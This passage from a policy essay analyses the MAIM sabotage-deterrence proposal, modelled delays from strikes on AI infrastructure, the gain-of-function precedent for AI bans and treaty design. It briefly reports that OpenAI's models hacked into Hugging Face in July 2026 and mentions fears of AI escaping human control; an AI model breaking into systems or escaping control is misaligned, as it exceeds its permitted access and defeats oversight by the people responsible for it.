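Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments with poor information might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make mistakes less likely. This is a good defence of the measures they recommend, but a weaker defence of the threat itself. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has prepared the attack and staked its reputation on carrying it out, so it is more likely to act on an ambiguous satellite photograph. The RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path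 to Superintelligence*.

### What would count as a bid for dominance?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development will produce any event as unmistakable as a missile launch. They worry that a country could advance in small steps, adding a few thousand chips at a time and leaving slightly more of its research to AI each month, with no single step seeming worth a war.

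Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people would be a clear enough line, and that a vague line can also work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has taken down the grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". If a government misjudged the line, it would find out through minor sabotage.

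David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, thinks this line comes far too late. In *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI but expressing only his own views, he lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain the line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
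5. It has the will to do so.
6. The harm it threatens outweighs what the other side could gain.
7. The other side's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

If automated research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would have no time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years. Even if they are right, a foreign government would struggle to tell when a developer was close to automating its research. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and its developers can give it new abilities after training. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic suggests that machines may take over research gradually.

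Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a state could threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but the state would need those inspections to know which project to sabotage. Without them, it would have to threaten something it could already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and the rival would regard that as blackmail.

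He would move the line back to advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see from outside. That would fix much of the problem, but states would have to give up some useful AI long before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines once inspections make them enforceable.

### Would the threat work?

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and gives a probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

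Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down, which could lead to war. Delaney's numbers are personal guesses, but if they are right, such a confrontation is about two-thirds as likely as success.

The doubts behind the numbers are mostly about what the two governments would believe. Chinese leaders might think that today's kind of AI will never reach superintelligence, or that they can catch up or steal the finished model. A reader replied to Wildeford and Delaney that theft could itself be a form of sabotage, because it narrows the American lead that China fears. American leaders might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

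China would also have to consider American retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could go further by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. This would be risky, but it would preserve the chance of an American victory, which some in Washington may not want to give up.

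Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where the victim of an attack knows who is responsible and can be confident of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards, and that an anonymous cyberattack can do this as well as one with a known author. They are right about that, but the saboteur still has to worry about how the victim will respond.

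Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. If someone corrupts a model during training, its developers can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet likewise slowed Iran's enrichment without stopping it. In the strategy exercises Abecassis has seen, teams playing the two countries constantly sabotaged each other's AI but only slowed each other down.

Sabotage that often fails is a weak deterrent when the prize is this large. If a government thinks winning would be worth 100 times what the project costs, the project remains worthwhile on average unless sabotage stops it more than 99% of the time. Cautious leaders might give up sooner, especially if they feared a war, but ambitious or frightened ones might not. The saboteur could compensate by threatening wider punishment, such as attacks on the rival's economy, but that would be much more dangerous.

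Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. It would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it kept refusing to negotiate after several rounds of minor sabotage, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". They don't spell these out, but the remaining steps on their list include missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.)

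Mazarr doubts that anyone would believe a threat of sabotage. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat also creates a perverse incentive to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

The attacker may be the leading state, whereas in MAIM it is the state that is behind. In the RAND working paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but they thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

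American strategists have begun to discuss this openly. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, published a report urging the United States to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough, with strikes on Chinese data centres among the options (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*).

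### How much time an attack would buy

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* uses a quantitative model of the two countries to estimate how long physical attacks would delay superintelligence. The modeller picks an amount of training computation that a superintelligence might need, then calculates when each country could reach that amount with and without an attack. The calculation uses "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

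The model starts from a forecast of chip production and assumes that more computing power also speeds up algorithmic research. China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power, and the modeller expects this to fall to 9% by the time of an attack as the United States restricts imports, smuggling and remote access. The country under attack keeps building data centres on its original schedule, whatever the cost. The attacker can hit data centres, chip factories or both:

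| Attack | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing computing power, starting with the largest sites | Very little delay |
| Destroy the main factories of TSMC and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Do both | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

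Bombing data centres alone achieves little because chip supplies are growing fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and would triple its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units. A year later, the country has added 200 units as planned and has 210 instead of 300, which puts it about four months behind schedule. After another year, it has 810 instead of 900 and is only five weeks behind.

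The modeller expects even extensive attacks to delay progress by about one to five years. In the modelling, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. An earlier attack would work better, particularly against chip factories, but governments would have much less evidence that it was necessary.

The country under attack could also recover some of the lost time by taking chips from other companies. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving computing power to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. A weaker attack could help the company. Suppose it had 20 of a country's 100 units of computing power and used 37% of them to serve customers, leaving about 13 for research. If an attack destroyed half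 the country's computing power, the company could end up with 45 units for research, more than three times what it had before.

Several assumptions could make the estimated delay too short. Investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centres that could be bombed, and the government might not replace their money. The attacker could also hit power stations or kill researchers, which the model leaves out. Most importantly, the model assumes that AI increasingly automates its own improvement. If this happened slowly, the surviving chips would be less useful and the delay would be longer. The estimate could also be too long, because several dozen targets would be hard to destroy in a nuclear-armed country, and a partly successful attack would cause a shorter delay.

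China would have the harder task because it would need to destroy more sites with forces less able to strike overseas. Attacking TSMC would also cut off many of the chips Chinese companies use. An American attack on TSMC would mean bombing a partner. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race already makes a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

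The modeller also doubts that the extra years would be used well. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would probably move its AI work into protected military sites and focus on defeating its attacker, giving less attention to safety. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that they never promised a permanent halt. They hope MAIM will hold for some years until states agree on something more stable, and even a short delay could help with that. But the delay would have to come mostly from the threat of sabotage rather than an actual attack, because a country that has just been attacked is unlikely to cooperate.

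### Deterrence and a treaty

MAIM is unlikely to replace a treaty for long. Without an agreed limit, each government would have to guess what the other would tolerate, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. But MAIM could begin now, because governments need no new law to spy on each other or prepare cyberattacks. Fear of those attacks might slow a reckless project while diplomats negotiated a treaty.

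The case for using deterrence to support a treaty is stronger than the case for using it alone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect violations and stop them, and that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. Delaney agrees that if MAIM held, both countries would benefit from reliable verification. MAIM most lacks a clear line and inspectors who can tell a chatbot service from a bid for dominance, and a treaty could supply both.

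But the same threat could ruin the treaty before anyone signed it. A government that expected sabotage would see the draft's register of chip clusters as a list of targets and have good reason to omit its most important sites.

Some critics would therefore drop the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their societies better able to withstand cyberattacks and other harm from AI. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side will face a single moment when it must strike or lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Resilience would make an attack less tempting, but Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make a limit on training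 much harder to verify. The plan also does little to stop a country from building an AI it can't control.

A narrower promise would fit a treaty better. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even after fighting each other. The United States and China could similarly promise not to sabotage any data centre that was registered and open to inspectors, and keep the threat of sabotage for hidden ones. Registering a data centre would then make it safer than hiding it.

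## Whether the gain-of-function record shows that an AI ban would fail

Any treaty, even a narrow promise not to sabotage registered data centres, needs governments willing to agree to it. Several people who fear advanced AI have argued that the history of gain-of-function research shows governments won't agree. They reason that governments did not ban that research after a pandemic that may have begun in a laboratory, so they doubt governments would ban something far more profitable.

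### The argument in the 2022 debates

Much of this debate took place in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. In one thread, a supporter of political action said it had a better than 50% chance of success if people seriously tried. A sceptic replied that campaigners should first get gain-of-function research banned, arguing that they would learn a lot if they won this easier fight and would lose their optimism sooner if they didn't.

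In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea that the first company to build safe AGI should use it to shut down its competitors by force. He thought the company could instead show influential outsiders what its systems could do, and the outsiders would then help bring in regulation. John Wentworth, another researcher, asked how a demonstration would get governments to stop dangerous AI "in a world which does not actually ban gain-of-function research".

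Nate Soares of MIRI made the argument at more length that October in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A warning shot is a disaster bad enough to alert people to a danger but not to end everything. Soares had told colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He thought the practice run should have been far easier, because the public often pays for the laboratories and the only force behind the research was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it’s cool and might be helpful". AI has an enormous industry behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He wrote that campaigners had still achieved approximately nothing on pandemic policy after nearly two years.

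The argument has four premises:

1. COVID-19 gave governments a clear warning about dangerous laboratory research.
2. They did not ban the research.
3. Banning it would have been easier than banning large AI training runs.
4. Governments that fail at an easier task after a clear warning will also fail at a harder one.

According to a commenter on *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, MIRI considered a coordinated ban or slowdown and decided it was practically impossible, for the same reason. Three years later, MIRI published a draft treaty. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think a ban is unlikely and still prefer it to every other plan.

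### Was COVID-19 a clear warning?

Many officials never saw the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Fabian Schimpf, replying to Soares, pointed out that the official account was a natural origin, which a ban on laboratory work would have contradicted. A user called Roko expected significant action if strong technical evidence of a leak appeared. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the dispute also became partisan and pushed a technical argument that experts had been having for decades into America's culture wars.

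Rob Bensinger, defending Soares, answered that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too, so a sincere belief in a natural origin does not explain all of their inaction. He also thought an AI warning would be harder to interpret. An official who suspects a laboratory leak could easily come to believe in one, but an early AI accident would involve a system much weaker than the superintelligence people fear. Another user expected people to explain such an accident away, for instance by calling the company's chief executive evil.

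*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, another LessWrong post, argues that a disaster is more likely to lead to strict regulation when the public can blame an industry for it. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, but the public blamed the nuclear industry, and regulation became so strict that new plants were uneconomical. Most people, however, saw COVID-19 as a natural disaster. The post predicts that if the media could pin millions of deaths on one AI company, the government would come close to shutting down AI research.

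American orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, which weakens the nuclear example. One reply to the post said that military uses of nuclear power had largely escaped regulation. Another noted that the United States could prevent meltdowns at home by regulating its own plants, whereas a pandemic can start anywhere. It might also be unclear what to blame for a disaster. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts arguing for a year over whether an AI, hackers, terrorists or an accident had set it off.

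In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and nobody disputed whose models they were. The White House met AI companies the next month, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September, but Congress has passed no limit on training. This suggests that identifying who caused an incident is not enough to bring about a limit. However, the harm was minor, so the incident is weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster.

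Public attention may also have been on other issues. One reader asked Soares whether the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good and funds much work on both risks, had seriously worked on a gain-of-function ban. A user, LawrenceC, wrote that far more people at its conferences were interested in AI policy than in biological risks, and that even the biosecurity people mostly worked on other things. But some officials had understood the danger for years. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that in early 2012, American officials summoned a virologist from Michigan to a conference room in Maryland to read the bird flu papers. A foreign government considered one draft too risky to post or email.

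### Do governments that fail at easy tasks fail at hard ones?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Soares that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. He put the chance that governments would behave sanely on AI at perhaps 10%, and called COVID-19 just one example.

A user called Mau cited nuclear non-proliferation as a harder task that governments had managed. A nuclear bomb is worth far more to most states than an enhanced flu virus. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. LawrenceC agreed that non-proliferation was probably harder than a gain-of-function ban, but noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on the smaller states they protected.

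The nuclear example is limited evidence that an AI ban could work, because the superpowers stopped other countries from getting the bomb but kept their own. The draft AI treaty would ask the United States and China to give up the most advanced work themselves while also stopping everyone else. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging about third countries, but much less so about the United States and China, which matter most. Another reader gave the gloomier example of Western governments building an atomic bomb as fast as they could after scientists warned them that one was possible.

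Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". His examples were chemical weapons, which armies found of limited use, human cloning, and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, for which industry found substitutes. Gain-of-function research fits this list less well than it appears to, because virologists do want it, and they are the experts governments consult about viruses. A small group that cares a great deal can often outlast a public that mildly favours a ban. AI companies care at least as much as virologists do and have far more money.

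The failure to ban gain-of-function research is still some evidence that an AI ban would fail, and the easier that ban would have been, the stronger the evidence. Suppose someone initially gives a 20% chance that governments would ban dangerous AI after a disaster. Suppose also that governments capable of this would still have failed to ban gain-of-function research 60% of the time, because the pandemic's origin was disputed and few people campaigned, while incapable governments would have failed 95% of the time. The estimate then falls only to about 14%. If capable governments would have failed just 20% of the time, it falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Soares and Kokotajlo could look at the same record and disagree about how much hope was left.

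The American restrictions on chip exports to China, introduced in October 2022, show that the United States can act forcefully on AI. It had never imposed anything so costly on dangerous biology, so it was already treating AI as a more serious subject. Some forum users concluded that the gain-of-function record therefore doesn't show that an AI ban would fail. But the United States adopted the controls largely to stay ahead of China, which is also a reason to refuse a ban.

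The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah told Soares that they had mainly hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies, rather than governments, behaved. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated how likely warning shots were to turn a catastrophe into a good outcome by any route. He gave a 75% chance that at least one would happen, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference. The product is about 0.7%, which he considered fairly high for a single way of reducing the risk.

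### What the July 2026 policy adds

When Soares wrote his post, the restrictions on gain-of-function research had been getting weaker. The 2014 funding pause had ended in 2017, and a 2021 Senate bill to make the pause permanent had stalled. A user called Vaniver recalled that the bill would also have cut off federal money to any institution that did such research. Wentworth softened his view before governments did more. In a later review of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he wrote that he should lose some credit as a forecaster because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research, though he still did not expect a ban.

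The July 2026 policy is the best new evidence against Soares, whose "approximately nothing" is no longer a fair description. The world's largest funder of medical research now refuses to pay for the most dangerous experiments. It adopted this policy over the objections of a leading scientific society and without any agreement on where the pandemic came from.

The policy also supports the pessimists' case. It limits only American federal funding, and a later president could withdraw it, just as Trump replaced the policy he inherited. It came more than six years after the pandemic began. If governments responded as slowly to an AI disaster, algorithms could improve enough in that time for a training run equivalent to the largest of 2026 to fall below the draft treaty's limit.

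The policy has also given people a new way to argue about AI. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compares the Hugging Face incident to a laboratory leak. He wants companies to have to report such incidents, and wants Trump to start working out with Xi how both countries could pace AI development. But he calls the ban on gain-of-function funding an "extreme approach" that the government should never apply to AI. Someone can therefore support the gain-of-function ban and draw a lesson from it for AI, yet still oppose an AI ban.

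### The two bans compared

Soares called the biological problem "ridiculously easier". That is right about getting governments to agree, but in several respects an AI ban would be easier to enforce:

| | Gain-of-function research | Large training runs | Which is easier to ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs | Almost none outside an ordinary laboratory | Heavy power use and cooling at large sites, little at small ones | Training runs |
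| Bottlenecks in supply | DNA suppliers, whom a laboratory can avoid by mutating a virus it already has | A handful of firms make advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them | Training runs |
| Capable actors | Over 100 high-containment laboratories, and many less secure ones | A few companies for the largest runs, many more at the draft treaty's limit | Training runs, for now |
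| Profit | Little, mostly research grants | Enormous | Gain-of-function research |
| Military value | Low, because a contagious virus can spread back to the attacker | High, and both leading governments think so | Gain-of-function research |
| Copying the result | Easy to send as a sequence, hard to turn into a virus | Easy to send as a file, and usable at once by anyone with enough chips | Gain-of-function research, slightly |
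| Time from violation to harm | A worker could catch the virus on the first day | Usually weeks of training first, and the harm may come much later or never | Training runs |

A large model may fill a terabyte, far more than the genome of a flu virus, which is about 13,500 letters long and fits in an email. But running the model requires only computers, which a ban on new training runs would not take away, while making the virus from its genome requires a laboratory and considerable skill.

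Because advanced AI has military value, each government wants to have it and wants its rivals not to. No government worries much that a rival's virologists are getting too good at adapting flu to ferrets, so none has pressed hard for inspections of foreign flu laboratories. Fear of a rival's AI could lead to much more serious negotiations, or to a faster race.

The gain-of-function record is mostly evidence about political will, where an AI ban is at a disadvantage. Governments never agreed on a worldwide ban, so they never found out whether they could enforce one. Good enforcement is arguably worth nothing without agreement, but it also makes agreement more likely, because a government is more willing to give something up if it can check that its rival has done the same. The United States rejected the 2001 biological weapons protocol partly because it thought the inspections would not catch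 cheats. Inspections under an AI ban would have a better starting point, because inspectors could count chips in large data centres instead of searching many freezers for one altered virus.

### A gain-of-function ban as practice

Some people on LessWrong concluded that campaigning for a worldwide gain-of-function ban would be a useful rehearsal for AI bans. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* gives the main reasons. Campaigners would either learn what works or run into obstacles they would meet again with AI. Mistakes would also do less harm than in an AI campaign, where a clumsy attempt at regulation could turn the industry hostile and give one political party a reputation as the anti-AI party. The other party might then oppose regulation on principle.

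Another supporter compared the idea to solving a simplified version of a hard technical problem. Campaigners would still have to define the forbidden work, persuade several governments and prevent cheating, but they wouldn't face opposition from a trillion-dollar industry. LawrenceC liked the plan partly because the movement would benefit from a clear win.

The same post raises the serious objection that leading biosecurity experts seemed to think there were easier ways to make the world safer. If they are right, the campaign would use up political support that they could use for other measures, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders. A contributor to *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned against advocacy in the style of "Biosecurity Is Simple, I Would Just Ban All GOF". Outsiders who mainly care about AI are especially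 likely to sound like that.

One critic pointed out that if the practice campaign for a gain-of-function ban took eight years to succeed, it might be too late for an AI ban. The skills might not transfer well, since gain-of-function campaigners in the United States deal mostly with NIH and universities, while AI campaigners deal with some of the richest companies in the world. Inspectors would also learn nothing about chips from enforcing a biological ban.

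Using a real field of medicine to practise banning research can also hurt people. NIH's suspensions of July 2025 held up much tuberculosis research. A gain-of-function ban needs to be worth having for its own sake, and the people who will have to live under it should design it. AI campaigners could learn a lot just by studying the American record.

### Is an AI agreement premature?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, makes a different case against an AI treaty in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He thinks governments cannot yet say precisely what they would be agreeing to prevent. In his view, arms agreements work when they have specific thresholds, such as the range and payload limits that the Missile Technology Control Regime uses to restrict missile exports, and nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. He suspects that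 commentators and members of Congress like blanket bans because such bans let them skip "the hard work of identifying the actual specifics of risk".

Lewis also argues that a successful agreement needs a shared fear, such as the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created. He thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States, and that China might use negotiations to slow American progress. He writes that in past arms talks, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He would rather amend existing weapons treaties, because AI is not itself a weapon and may never need its own treaty.

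The MIRI draft treaty does specify thresholds, in FLOP and in numbers of chips. These measure danger only indirectly, but so do range and payload, which don't determine who will fire a missile or at what. The missile rules originally covered missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead needed, and members widened them in the early 1990s to deal with chemical and biological weapons. The draft treaty likewise lets officials lower its limits. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP also deals with part of Lewis's worry about China, because it forbids both the largest American runs and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of 10²⁵ would have stopped the American runs but allowed DeepSeek-V3.

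Lewis's argument is stronger when he asks for thresholds that last. The missile regime had its first major revision after several years, but a FLOP limit could be badly out of date in two years. The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose has lasted much better, but a similar test for AI would not cover what the AI treaty's drafters fear most, a system that escapes the control of people who meant no harm. Amending the existing weapons treaties would not cover it either, for the same reason.

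The disagreement is largely about which risk the agreement is for. If the worry is that someone will use AI to design a virus, Lewis's approach is sensible, and governments can start with the rules they have. But if the worry is loss of control, waiting until the risk is well understood could mean waiting until someone has built a system that poses it. Lewis's claim that the main powers won't talk about AI looks weaker now, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a regular dialogue on its risks. They have still not announced a shared account of those risks, which was the first thing he said an agreement would need.
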